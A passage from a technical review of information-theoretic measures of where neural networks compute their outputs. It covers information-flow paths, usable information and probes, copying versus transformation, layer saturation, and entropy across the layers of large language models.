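The path algorithm leaves out C because C is not an input node for the message and receives no M-information flow. It marks C as invalid and returns only the path A₀ → A₁ → B₂. The message took this route, but B could not have recovered the message without the value from C.

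### The cost of testing every set

Searching for paths is fast once we know which connections carry M-information flow, but finding those connections can take an enormous number of tests. A system of N nodes has up to N² connections at each step, including those from nodes to their own memory, and these form up to 2^(N²) sets. Venkatesh and colleagues consider that many tests prohibitive for more than five or six fully connected nodes.

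Sparse wiring makes it feasible to analyze larger systems. The brain's reward network, for example, has 11 nodes and only 17 of 121 possible connections, so each connection needs one test for each of the 65,536 sets of other connections to condition on. But with a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 3,300 of these tests would on average detect a dependence even if the connection carried no information about M. A stricter threshold prevents this but can also miss weak flows.

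The guarantee also requires noiseless recordings of every connection, including each node's memory. This requirement is much easier to meet in artificial networks than in brains. In Hintze and Adami's digit network, each hidden neuron sends the same value to all the output neurons, so we can condition on neurons instead of connections. This leaves 524,288 sets of other neurons to condition on for each of the 20 neurons. Most of these tests would probably be unnecessary, because a neuron qualifies if it alone has any mutual information with the numeral. But if nearly every neuron qualifies, the method does not narrow down where the network computes its answer.

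### The path depends on the message

The three-bit program from the first section, which outputs (A XOR B) AND C, shows how strongly M-information flow depends on the choice of message. The inputs A, B and C are present at step 0, the XOR node's result and a stored copy of C at step 1, and only the output at step 2. The table shows which values carry M-information flow.

| Message | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
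|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | None | None |
| C | C | Copy of C | Output |
| A and B | A, B | XOR result | Output |
| A, B and C | A, B, C | XOR result, copy of C | Output |

If the message is A, its flow stops at the XOR gate. The program discards B there, and without B the result contains no information about A. The path guarantee doesn't apply because the output has no mutual information with A. Yet the output depends on A, so an input can affect the output even when no information-flow path connects them.

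If the message is the entire input, every value in a deterministic system carries M-information flow unless it is constant, because the input determines every value. Venkatesh and colleagues show with a small network for Fourier transforms that a narrower message can be more revealing. When the message only determines whether the input signal is 0, 0, 0, 0 or 1, 0, 1, 0, just the half of the network that handles the even-numbered samples carries M-information flow.

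Following even a well-chosen message shows its route but doesn't identify the step that computes the output. Nodes that copy the message, invert it or combine it with other values can all lie on the same kind of path. In Bohm and colleagues' delay line, for example, a bit's path would run unbroken through the gates that encrypt and decrypt it, although those gates only delay it.

Measuring the amount of flow doesn't solve this problem. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest measuring it by the largest value of I(M;X(E)|X(S)) over all sets S. In a deterministic system with the entire input as the message, this maximum is the entropy of the value on the connection. As we saw in the first section, entropy does not distinguish a gate that combines two bits from a wire that passes on one of them.

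A path can also include connections that the system doesn't use. If two connections bring the same information to a node, both carry M-information flow, even if the node's output depends on only one of them.

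## Where does information become usable for the output?

Some networks keep all the information about their input in every layer. One way to build such a network is to split a layer's values into two halves, u and v, and have the next layer hold u and v + f(u) for some function f. Subtracting f(u) recovers v, however complicated f is, so the step loses no information. In a stack of such layers, Shannon's measures have the same value at every layer, even when calculated exactly, so they cannot show where the network computes its output.

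The smallest example starts with two independent fair bits, A and B, and replaces them with A and A XOR B. Both pairs have an entropy of 2 bits and contain 1 bit of information about A XOR B. But an observer can read A XOR B directly from the second pair and has to compute it from the first.

### Information for a limited observer

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure the difference between the information that data contains and the information that an observer with limited computing power can use. Their example is intercepted encrypted messages. The messages have as much Shannon information about the sender's plans as the plain text has, because an opponent with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. They are almost useless to anyone with ordinary computers, and decrypting them creates usable information.

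The analyst first chooses a predictor class V, the set of predictors that the observer may use. Each predictor f receives a value x and gives a probability for every possible value of Y. The observer's uncertainty is the average surprise of the best predictor in the class, and usable information is the amount by which seeing X reduces it:

$$H_V(Y|X) = \inf_{f \in V}\; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right]$$

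$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y|\varnothing) - H_V(Y|X)$$

Here inf means the lowest value the predictors can reach or approach, and ∅ means the predictor receives no input. Predictors in the class must be able to ignore their input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, the formulas give ordinary conditional entropy and mutual information.

Suppose V contains only logistic predictors, which add up weighted inputs and a constant and convert the sum to a probability. When such a predictor is given A and B, its sums for the inputs 0,1 and 1,0 add up to the same total as its sums for 0,0 and 1,1, so it can't give both of the first two a higher probability of A XOR B being 1 than both of the others. Its best prediction is 50% every time, which leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty and gives 0 bits of usable information. When it is given the XOR node, a large enough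 weight brings the uncertainty as close to zero as we like, so the usable information is 1 bit. The Shannon information is 1 bit both at the inputs and at the XOR node.

Usable information can rise from one processing step to the next because the data processing inequality does not hold for it. It can also fall, even when the step is reversible. For example, suppose A and B are independent fair bits, and a step replaces the pair (A, B) with (A, A XOR B). A logistic predictor gets 1 bit about B from the first pair but none from the second. The step makes A XOR B easier for the predictor to read, but makes B harder.

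### The predictor determines the location

The three-bit program from the first section, which outputs (A XOR B) AND C, shows how much usable information depends on the predictor class. The table gives the usable information about the output at each stage, in bits.

| Predictor | From A, B and C | From the XOR node and C | From the output | Where it increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any function | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0.811 | Nowhere |
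| Logistic, reading all values | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.811 | XOR gate |
| Logistic, reading one value | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | AND gate |

A logistic predictor can compute an AND but not an XOR. Once it can read the XOR gate's output, it can compute the AND itself, so the AND gate seems to contribute nothing. If the predictor may read only one value, it can't compute the AND either, and the increase in usable information moves to the final AND gate.

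Matching the predictor to the network avoids an arbitrary choice at the last hidden layer of a classifier, because an output layer that adds up weighted values can use only what a linear predictor can. For an earlier layer, the matching class would contain everything that the remaining layers could compute with suitable weights. Usable information increases only where a layer does something that the predictor cannot do by itself. With this class it could never increase from one layer to the next, because a predictor at the earlier layer could carry out the step between the two and then apply any predictor allowed at the later one.

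*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also describes a conditional version of usable information, which measures how much one variable adds to another for the same limited observer. In a deterministic network, a later layer adds no Shannon information about the label once the earlier layer is known. But the XOR node adds 1 bit about A XOR B for a logistic predictor that already has A and B.

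### Probes

Researchers estimate usable information with probes, small classifiers trained to read a label from a layer's activity without changing the network. The estimate is the label's entropy minus the probe's average surprise. According to Spiridonov and colleagues, Alain and Bengio trained linear probes on the layers of deep convolutional networks and found that the classes became easier to separate with depth. *Use and usability* (2026) interprets such results as reformatting, in which the early layers contain the information in a tangled form and intermediate layers convert it into one that a linear decoder can read.

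*Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) applies the same formula to successive layers of language models to follow information from the prompt towards the answer. The uncertainty without any input is the same for every layer, so the paper compares layers using only the conditional term.

Limiting the predictors also makes estimation easier. Xu and colleagues prove that if the class of predictors is not too complex, the error shrinks as the sample grows, typically in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. But even a linear probe can hit a version of the estimate ceiling. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are samples, the probe can nearly always fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. Researchers therefore have to score the probe on examples it was not trained on.

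Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Hewitt and Liang recommended probes that do well on the real labels but badly on a control task that gives each word a fixed random label, since success on the control task would reflect memorising. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue instead in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* for the best-performing probe available. They treat probing as a way to estimate Shannon information. Apart from sampling error, every probe gives a lower bound on this information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound.

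Their own argument makes that estimate less interesting. They studied BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers that depends on the whole sentence. If different sentences always produce different numbers, the sentence can be recovered from them, so BERT's representation contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. The argument holds only if we ignore rounding, but it doesn't depend on training, so it would apply just as well to a network with random weights.

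Pimentel and colleagues also measured how well probes could identify a word's part of speech, for example whether "love" is a noun or a verb. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same numbers in every sentence. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the one that did best on validation data.

| Language | Entropy of the part of speech (bits) | Left after reading BERT | Left after reading fastText |
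|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Pimentel and colleagues found that BERT did better than fastText in only five of the 11 languages they tested. Yet fastText's representations can't contain more Shannon information than BERT's, because BERT's identify both the word and its context. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative results to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data. This means their probes measured usable information, and in Finnish and Turkish the simpler representation was easier to use. They conclude that research should focus on ease of extraction, and mention Xu and colleagues' theory as a possible way to define it.

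A deliberately limited probe is more useful than the strongest one for finding where a network computes its output, as long as researchers report the limit. *Use and usability* notes that a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information.

### Does a stronger decoder change the picture?

Spiridonov and colleagues' reconstruction score, described in the section on measured entropy, is closely related to usable information. Xu and colleagues show that the fraction of variation that a linear formula explains is a special case of usable information, apart from a scaling factor. But the reconstruction score measures how readable the layer's input stays, whether or not the task requires that input.

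Spiridonov and colleagues tested how much the choice of decoder matters by adding a hidden layer to the decoder, with up to 16 times as many neurons as the convolutional layer has output channels. Where the convolutional layer was a real bottleneck, wider decoders kept recovering more of the input. The comparison between trained and random weights depended less on the decoder. In 18 of 20 cases, the linear and widest decoders gave the same result on whether training had made the input easier or harder to recover.

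They also copied single properties of the trained weights onto random weights. Copying only the directions a layer responds to, and not how strongly it amplifies each, improved recovery in 11 of 13 models. Copying only the strengths, or matching how often each channel was active, tended to make recovery worse. Training thus has opposing effects on how much of its input a layer preserves, which may help explain why the net effect differs between networks.

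### Copying, transforming and combining

A different approach is to divide ordinary information according to what happened to it on the way. Kolchinsky and Corominas-Murtra (2019), in *Decomposing information into copying versus transformation*, separate messages that arrive unchanged from messages that arrive systematically altered. For a message x, let a be the probability of receiving x when the source has sent it, and b the overall probability of receiving x. The copy information is

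$$D_{\text{copy}}(x) = a\log_2\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b} \quad \text{if } a > b$$

and zero otherwise. Whatever else the received message reveals about x being sent is transformation information. Averaging each part over the messages gives two amounts that add up to the mutual information. Kolchinsky and Corominas-Murtra prove that this is the only measure that meets their four requirements. The central one is that, if the overall distribution of received messages stays the same, a higher chance of receiving x unchanged must not lower its copy information.

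A wire that carries a random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, has 1 bit of copy information, and a NOT gate has 1 bit of transformation information. A second NOT gate turns all of it back into copy information, so either kind of information can increase with further processing.

The result depends on what counts as a copy. If a step passes on two bits but flips one, no message arrives unchanged, so both bits count as transformed even though one was copied. Kolchinsky and Corominas-Murtra therefore allow a loss function, which specifies how different two messages are. A loss function is necessary when the source and destination have different sets of values, as two layers of a network usually do. Even if the layers are the same size, someone has to decide which neurons in one correspond to which neurons in the next.

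Lizier and colleagues' information modification, introduced in the first section, concerns the combination of sources instead. In Lizier and colleagues' 2013 proposal, modification isn't a third quantity to add to storage and transfer. For a node with state Z, one source Y and next state Z′, storage and transfer already account for everything:

$$I(Z';Z,Y) = I(Z;Z') + I(Y;Z'|Z)$$

The first term is storage and the second is transfer. Modification is the synergistic part of the transfer. If Z′ is a copy of Y, the transfer is 1 bit and the modification is zero. If Z′ is Y XOR Z, the transfer is again 1 bit, but all of it is modification.

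The next table compares the two approaches for gates with independent fair inputs X and Y. The copied and transformed amounts refer to the information the gate's output has about X alone.

| Gate | Copied from X (bits) | Transformed from X (bits) | Synergy of X and Y (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire from X | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| NOT X | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X AND Y | 0.311 | 0 | 0.189 to 0.5 |
| NOT (X AND Y) | 0 | 0.311 | 0.189 to 0.5 |
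| X XOR Y | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The decomposition into copying and transformation counts relabeling as transformation. It also gives zero for both at the XOR gate, because the output has no information about X alone. Synergy is closer to the everyday idea of computing, but its size depends on how the analyst defines redundancy, as the AND gate example in the section on redundancy shows.

Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano (2026), in *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation*, try to derive synergy from the geometry of probability distributions. For two sources, they construct one model in which the output depends only on the first source and another in which it depends only on the second. They define synergy as the smallest distance between the real system and any blend of the two models. This gives 1 bit for the XOR gate, as expected, and 0.272 bits for the AND gate, between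 the earlier answers of 0.189 and 0.5. Liardi and colleagues criticise existing measures for depending on a choice that the system doesn't determine, but their own definition is also a choice. They applied it to chaotic maps, mammalian brains and financial markets, but not to trained networks.

Measuring synergy at a particular place and moment is even harder. Lizier and colleagues showed that Williams and Beer's redundancy measure does not meet the requirements for such local values. In 2020, *Introducing a differentiable measure of pointwise shared information* still found no established measure of modification, and proposed a redundancy measure that gives local values. It also suggested looking for the inputs that maximise a mechanism's synergy. This would show that an XOR gate can combine two bits, even when its measured synergy is zero because one input never changes.

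Even a perfect measure of modification would not show where a system computes its output, because it would also pick out the XOR gates in Bohm and colleagues' delay line.

### Layers that add nothing to the result

Shenk, Richter and colleagues (2019), in *Spectral Analysis of Latent Representations*, proposed a much cheaper measure, which they call layer saturation. It has nothing to do with activation saturation, where neurons are pressed against the limits of their range. If a layer has 64 neurons, its response to an image is a point in a space with 64 dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Saturation is the share of directions needed to explain a chosen part δ of the total variance:

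$$s = \frac{\text{number of directions needed to explain } \delta}{\text{number of neurons or channels in the layer}}$$

Shenk and colleagues set δ to 99%. In networks too large for their task of classifying small photographs, they found that a long run of later layers had low saturation. The same network had lower saturation when it only had to tell cats from dogs.

Richter, Shenk and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Saturation during Training*, used logistic probes to check which layers contribute to the result. They trained ResNet18, a convolutional network designed for images 224 pixels wide, on photographs 32 pixels wide. According to the probes, the early, highly saturated layers improved the classification and the later ones added nothing. When they enlarged the photographs to 1,024 pixels, the pattern reversed. The layers contributed most evenly at 224 pixels.

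In another network, VGG19, they removed the tail and retrained what was left. The number of parameters fell from 20.2 million to 2.4 million, and accuracy rose from 86.6% to 89.4%. The task evidently didn't require those layers. But because the shortened network was retrained, the experiment doesn't show that the original one could have done without them.

The variance threshold, δ, affects whether the directions kept are enough to preserve accuracy. Richter and colleagues tested thresholds by keeping only the directions needed to explain a fraction δ of the variance in every layer of trained networks. In 26 copies of VGG13, keeping 99% of the variance lowered accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points. Keeping 99.6% made no detectable difference, and keeping 99.9% raised accuracy by 0.17 points. VGG19 needed a threshold of about 99.95%, which still kept only 1,841 of 5,860 directions.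 *Exploring the Properties and Evolution of Neural Network Eigenspaces during Training* (2021) nevertheless uses 99% and describes the directions kept as sufficient for the network's performance, although VGG13 lost some accuracy at that threshold.

Directions with little variance can matter because variance measures the size of a signal rather than its relevance. Suppose a layer has two independent neurons. One is equally often 10 or −10 and is unrelated to the label, and the other is 1 or −1 and holds the label. The first neuron accounts for 99.01% of the variance. At a 99% threshold, saturation is 50% and the discarded direction holds the label. At 99.5%, saturation is 100%. Like binned entropy, saturation can also change when a neuron is rescaled without affecting the network's output. If the second neuron's values were ten times as large, saturation would be 100% at either threshold.

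A layer can also have low saturation because it separates the classes well. If a layer with 512 neurons gives the same response to all images of a class, its responses to ten classes are ten points, which vary in at most nine directions. Its saturation is then below 2%, even if it is the first layer to separate the classes. A later layer that only passes the ten points on can have equally low saturation. Richter and colleagues needed the probes to tell which layers had improved the result, although saturation takes much less computation because they could calculate it during training.

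## What does entropy by layer show in large language models?

Layer saturation counts the directions needed to explain a chosen share of a layer's variation. Matrix-based entropy uses similar directions but does not require choosing a cut-off. Several recent studies have plotted it layer by layer in language models.

A language model splits a text into tokens and represents each token by a vector, which is a list of numbers (2,048 in Llama 3.2-1B). The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer of a typical model, attention heads bring in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a small network then processes each vector separately. The layer adds the results to the existing vectors. After the last layer, the model uses each vector to score every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The model therefore predicts how a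 text continues from the last token's vector alone, although the other vectors influence that vector through attention.

### Measuring how widely the vectors spread

To calculate matrix-based entropy, an analyst takes the vectors of N tokens at one layer and forms an N × N similarity matrix. Each entry is the dot product of two vectors, which is large if both are long and point in similar directions. The eigenvalues of this matrix, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, show how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each of several perpendicular directions. Dividing them by their sum gives shares that add up to 1, and the usual formula gives the entropy of these shares:

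$$p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j} \qquad S = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The table shows the result for four tokens.

| The four vectors | Shares | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, length 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Same direction, lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Length 1, every pair with a cosine of 0.9 | 0.925, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025 | 0.50 |
| Two identical pairs at right angles, length 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1 |
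| All at right angles, length 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2 |
| All at right angles, one of length 10, the others of length 1 | 0.971, 0.010, 0.010, 0.010 | 0.24 |

Matrix-based entropy is at most log₂ N bits, or the logarithm of the number of dimensions if that is smaller. A layer reaches this maximum only if its vectors are spread perfectly evenly, so matrix-based entropy can often distinguish layers whose binned entropy estimates are all at their maximum.

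Matrix-based entropy measures something other than Shannon information. Suppose four equally likely tokens are represented by vectors of lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the same direction. The vector identifies the token, so it carries 2 bits of information, but the matrix-based entropy is zero. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) states that the mutual information between the input and a layer is at most H(Z), and interprets H(Z) as matrix-based entropy. This example contradicts that interpretation.

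The data processing inequality doesn't apply to matrix-based entropy either. If a layer shortens the vector of length 10 in the last row to length 1, the entropy rises from 0.24 to 2 bits, even though the layer adds no information about the text.

The formula also doesn't include the output. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the correct next token is "a" after the first two and "b" after the last two. One layer gives them the vectors u, u, v, v and another gives them u, v, u, v, where u and v are perpendicular and have length 1. Both layers have an entropy of 1 bit, even though the vectors in the first determine the next token and those in the second give no information about it.

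We can detect the difference by calculating the entropy separately for the tokens followed by "a" and those followed by "b". In the first layer, both results are 0, so knowing the next token removes the full bit of entropy. In the second layer, both are 1, so it removes nothing. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) similarly examines structure in the relationship between a model's inputs and its vectors, not in the vectors alone. The thesis introduces an estimator called soft entropy and applies this kind of analysis to models with 1 million to 12 billion parameters. The results still depend on the choice of labels. Grouping vectors by a property of the input shows where the model represents that property, which may not be where it chooses the next token.

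### The dip in the middle layers

Skean and colleagues calculated prompt entropy, the entropy of the token vectors within a single text, on Wikipedia articles. In Pythia-410M, which predicts each token from the earlier ones, it dropped sharply in the middle layers and then rose again. In BERT, which reads a text in both directions, it stayed high throughout. In Mamba-370M, which uses a running internal state instead of attention, it varied less across layers than in Pythia.

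Training produces the dip in Pythia models. Entropy in the middle layers fell steadily between the first training step and the last (step 143,000), while entropy in the earliest layers changed little after the initial phase. The dip was also deeper in larger models, across sizes from 14 million to 1 billion parameters.

Skean and colleagues interpret the dip as compression, in which the middle layers discard unimportant details. Some of their tests fit this view. When they repeated tokens in the text, entropy fell sharply in the middle layers, as it should if the model detects the repetition. Random tokens raised the entropy mainly in the first few layers.

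Their measurements within layers suggest another possible explanation, that a few very long vectors caused much of the dip, as in the last row of the table. Entropy dropped markedly only after the step that adds a layer's results to the existing vectors. It was often only mildly lower at the other points they measured, including just after normalisation, which gives the vectors similar lengths before the attention heads use them. If long vectors did cause much of the dip, the model would have discarded much less than the entropy suggests, because the attention heads work with the normalised vectors. Repeating the measurement with all vectors scaled to the same length would show how much of the dip remains.

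Entropy also changes with further training. Qwen 2.5-Math had higher prompt entropy than the general model Qwen 2.5. Skean and colleagues attribute this to training on step-by-step reasoning, which they think makes the model preserve more context. But Qwen 2.5-Math was also trained on more mathematical text, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

### Do low-entropy layers represent meaning best?

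Many applications use a language model to turn a text into an embedding, a single vector that represents its meaning. They usually take the vector from the last layer. Skean and colleagues tested every layer on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, including classifying, clustering and ranking texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last. The average improvement was between 2% and 16%, depending on the model, and the best layer was often near the middle.

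Part of this improvement comes from choosing the best layer after comparing them all. The best of 20 or 30 layers will usually beat any single layer chosen in advance, even if the differences between layers are due to chance. This effect probably can't explain an improvement of 16%, but it might explain one of 2%.

The evidence linking these results to the entropy dip is weaker than the evidence for the results themselves. Skean and colleagues report strong associations between their measures and embedding performance across the layers of Pythia-410M, but they used distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and does not show whether good performance goes with low or high entropy. BERT's middle layers also did better than its last layer, although BERT has no pronounced dip. Of two models adapted from Llama 3 to produce better embeddings, one had higher prompt entropy than the original and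 the other had lower.

An earlier study, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), found that lower entropy in the intermediate layers of Llama3-8B was associated with better performance on a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, with a correlation of −0.43. The study calls this correlation strongly negative, but it accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in performance.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. They tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each with and without training to follow instructions, and two embedding models.

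In one test, Rizwan and colleagues used groups of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a misleading sentence that shared more words with the original than the paraphrase did but had a different meaning. For example, if the original placed a motorcycle inside a building, the misleading sentence used nearly the same words to place it outside. A layer passed if the vectors for the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the vector for the misleading sentence. The test covered 4,752 such groups of image captions, and another 125,000 comparisons used sentences about facts. When the researchers averaged the token vectors of each sentence, the success rate often fell briefly in the middle layers and then recovered. Only the later layers separated paraphrases from misleading sentences more reliably.

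Performance on embedding tasks, including classification, retrieval and judging similarity, followed a similar pattern. It improved in the early layers, dropped or stagnated in the middle ones, and then recovered. The best layers were usually among the last few, but not always the very last. In the weak region, at 40–60% of the model's depth, prompt entropy reached its lowest point and began to rise. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the model's representations are most compressed there but not most meaningful.

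They also trained linear probes to identify each token from its own vector. The probes did best in the first layers and worst around the middle, then improved before getting worse again near the end. The middle layers had therefore made the wording harder to read without making the meaning easier to read. The wording may still have been present in a form that linear probes can't detect.

The two studies' results differ partly because of the tasks they chose. Rizwan and colleagues found no weak middle region in clustering or ranking, which were two of the three task types used by Skean and colleagues. The studies also used different models. In the later study, one of the embedding models, a modified Gemma 3 in which every token can draw on the whole text, had a similar weak region even though its entropy stayed nearly constant across layers. Entropy cannot explain that weak region. Middle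 layers can therefore perform well without a dip in entropy, as in BERT, or poorly, as in this Gemma model.

### Choosing layers by their entropy

Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Surfing the Activation Wave*, used entropy to choose layers for speculative decoding. In this technique, a small draft model uses vectors from a few of a large model's layers to propose several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. This saves time if the large model accepts most of them. Developers usually pick the layers by position, but Goel and colleagues searched for sets of layers whose vectors, joined end to end, had the highest matrix-based entropy.

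They trained a separate draft model for each choice and counted the tokens accepted each time the large model ran. The table gives the averages for one of four settings.

| Layers used | Entropy, Qwen3-4B | Accepted tokens | Entropy, Llama-3.1-8B | Accepted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.044 | 4.00 | 0.530 | 4.40 |
| One layer chosen by entropy | 0.469 | 4.24 | 0.718 | 4.58 |
| Three layers chosen by position | 0.441 | 4.20 | 0.687 | 4.64 |
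| Three layers chosen by entropy | 0.627 | 4.29 | 0.910 | 4.59 |

In Qwen, higher entropy went with more accepted tokens. Across all four settings, the three layers chosen by entropy did 1.6–2.2% better than the three chosen by position. In Llama, the layers chosen by entropy did 1.0% worse on average, despite having much higher entropy. Goel and colleagues explain that Llama's layers are more alike, so the choice matters less. That may explain why entropy brought no gain, but it doesn't show that entropy identifies the best layers.

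Goel and colleagues also tested the three-layer set with the lowest entropy in Qwen, layers 0, 1 and 35 (counting from 0). They write that it consistently had the fewest accepted tokens, but this is true only among the three-layer sets. The last layer alone averaged slightly fewer in all four settings, for example 4.00 against 4.04.

Goel and colleagues used entropy to choose a single layer, but they also required it to come from the second half of the model because Llama's first layer had high entropy too. They picked layer 28 of Qwen's 36 layers and layer 26 of Llama's 32, both about four fifths of the way through.

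It is also unclear what Goel and colleagues' entropy values describe. Before calculating them, they divided the text into blocks of 32 tokens and averaged the vectors across blocks and across 200 sample conversations, which left 32 average vectors per layer. Averaging removes most of what distinguishes one text from another. The remaining differences may reflect a token's position in its block, or chance, more than the content of the text.

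Matrix-based entropy is close to zero in Qwen's last layer, yet the model predicts the next token from that layer's vectors. This illustrates how little the measure reveals about the output. The draft model has to predict several tokens ahead, so a layer can be excellent for one task and mediocre for the other.

### The entropy of learned binary codes

Matrix-based entropy usually compares tokens within a text. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, instead compared vectors at the same position in many texts. They trained an autoencoder to encode each vector in ones and zeros and reconstruct it from that code. For Llama 3.2-1B, each vector of 2,048 numbers became a code of 8,192 bits. Training penalised high entropy and correlation between bits, so that the code would use no more bits than it needed.

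Their estimate is the sum of the entropies of the individual bits, where qᵢ is the fraction of texts in which bit i is on:

$$H_{\text{code}} = -\sum_i \left[q_i\log_2 q_i + (1-q_i)\log_2(1-q_i)\right]$$

The paper's formula has only the first term in the brackets, so for a bit that is on half the time it gives 0.5 bits instead of the correct value of 1.

Adding up the entropies of single bits avoids the ceiling that sample size puts on a direct estimate of joint entropy. In a test on 65,536 artificial vectors, a direct estimate could not have exceeded 16 bits, but the sums matched known entropies of up to 512 bits. The bits in this test were independent by design. If bits are dependent, the sum can be too high, even with a penalty on correlation. For example, if A and B are independent fair bits, no two of A, B and A XOR B correlate, so the penalty has no effect. Their entropies add up to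 3 bits, but their joint entropy is 2 bits.

Cho and colleagues applied the method to 262,144 texts and trained a separate autoencoder for each layer and for positions 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024. The entropy rose as more text preceded the token and eventually levelled off. In deeper layers, it reached higher values and levelled off later. Entropy can increase with depth without violating the data processing inequality because attention keeps bringing in information from other positions.

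Cho and colleagues conclude that each layer has a fixed bandwidth and discards or distorts whatever exceeds it. The levelling off fits this idea, but it could also occur because distant text rarely helps predict the next token, so the model doesn't keep adding it. If a layer is full, storing a new fact should damage an old one, whereas a layer with spare capacity could hold both. The entropy curves don't distinguish between these cases.

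In a second experiment, the model judged whether film reviews were positive or negative after seeing between zero and eight solved examples. With more examples, accuracy improved and the entropy at the last token fell. Cho and colleagues suggest that the examples work by removing information that the task doesn't require. The lower entropy shows that the vectors varied less from prompt to prompt, but not which differences between prompts they stopped reflecting. Testing what was discarded would require measuring the information the vectors carry about particular features of the reviews.

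### Predictions, attention and routing

Studies of language models also use the word "entropy" for three other quantities. Analysts can compute these from probabilities that the model calculates, without having to estimate them from a sample of vectors.

The entropy of a layerwise prediction is the entropy measure closest to the model's output. The analyst takes a vector from an intermediate layer, applies the scoring step that normally follows the last layer, and calculates the entropy of the resulting next-token probabilities. *Entropy-Lens* (2025) tracks this quantity from layer to layer.

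A fall in entropy means the prediction has become more certain, but it may still be wrong. Entropy can also stay the same when the predicted tokens change. If one layer gives "Paris" and "Rome" a probability of 50% each and the next does the same for "Paris" and "Lyon", both have an entropy of 1 bit. To see the change, we need to look at the probabilities themselves or measure how far each layer's distribution is from the final one.

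High entropy in an early layer is ambiguous. The model may not yet have computed the next token, or it may hold the answer in a form that the final scoring step cannot read but a probe trained for that layer might. Low entropy in an early layer can be misleading. In a model that uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score them, the scoring step may just give the current token a high probability.

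Attention entropy measures how evenly a head spreads its attention over the tokens available to it. It is 3 bits if the head gives equal weight to eight tokens and zero if it attends to only one. A low value shows that the head is selective but does not show how much it contributes. A selective head might always attend to the first token and get almost nothing useful from it, while another head might average over hundreds of tokens to determine what language the text is in. The maximum entropy also grows with text length, so a fair comparison between heads requires texts of equal length.

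Routing entropy applies to models with experts, the alternative subnetworks described earlier. A router gives each expert a probability for each token. There are two entropies to consider, and they can be very different. Suppose a layer has four experts:

| Router | Average entropy for one token (bits) | Entropy of overall use (bits) | Information about the token in the choice of expert (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
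| Sends each token to one expert with certainty, using all four equally | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives all four experts equal probability for every token | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sends every token to the same expert | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the second minus the first. High entropy of overall use shows only that tokens are spread evenly across the experts, and low entropy for single tokens shows only that the router gives most of its weight to a few experts for each token. The difference between the two shows that the choice of expert depends on the token, but not what the expert does with it. Experts that learned the same function would get the same scores as experts with different roles.

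The five entropies in this section describe different things, so they can move in opposite directions without contradicting each other.

| Entropy of | What the distribution covers | What a fall means |
|---|---|---|
| Token vectors | Directions in the vector space | A few directions account for more of the total squared length |
| Binary codes | Values of each bit across many texts | The vectors vary less from text to text |
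| Layerwise predictions | Possible next tokens | The prediction is more certain |
| Attention weights | Tokens that a head can draw on | The head concentrates on fewer tokens |
| Expert routing | Experts in a layer | The router favours fewer experts |

The vectors within one text can become more similar in the middle layers, as in Pythia, while the vectors at a given position vary more and more between texts, as in Llama 3.2-1B.

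### Do the results agree on where the output forms?

The studies point to different layers. Skean and colleagues got the best embeddings from the middle layers, while Rizwan and colleagues usually got them from the last few. For their draft models, Goel and colleagues picked single layers about four fifths of the way through the network. In the binary codes, entropy increased gradually with depth, which doesn't single out any layer.

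None of these results directly shows where a model computes its next-token prediction. An embedding should represent the meaning of a whole text, most of which is irrelevant to the next token. After "The capital of France is", a model needs to produce "Paris", but an embedding also has to reflect that the text is about geography and is in English.

The output may form in the layers where embeddings get worse. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer can become too specialised in the task the model was trained for, and their experiments with image models support this idea. In four models that do not predict an image piece by piece, classification accuracy increased up to the final layers. In AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image much as a language model predicts the next token, accuracy peaked in the middle, where entropy also dipped. If the later layers of such models convert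 a general description into a specific prediction, embedding quality would peak before much of that conversion happens.

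## Do the measures agree with experiments that disable or alter parts?

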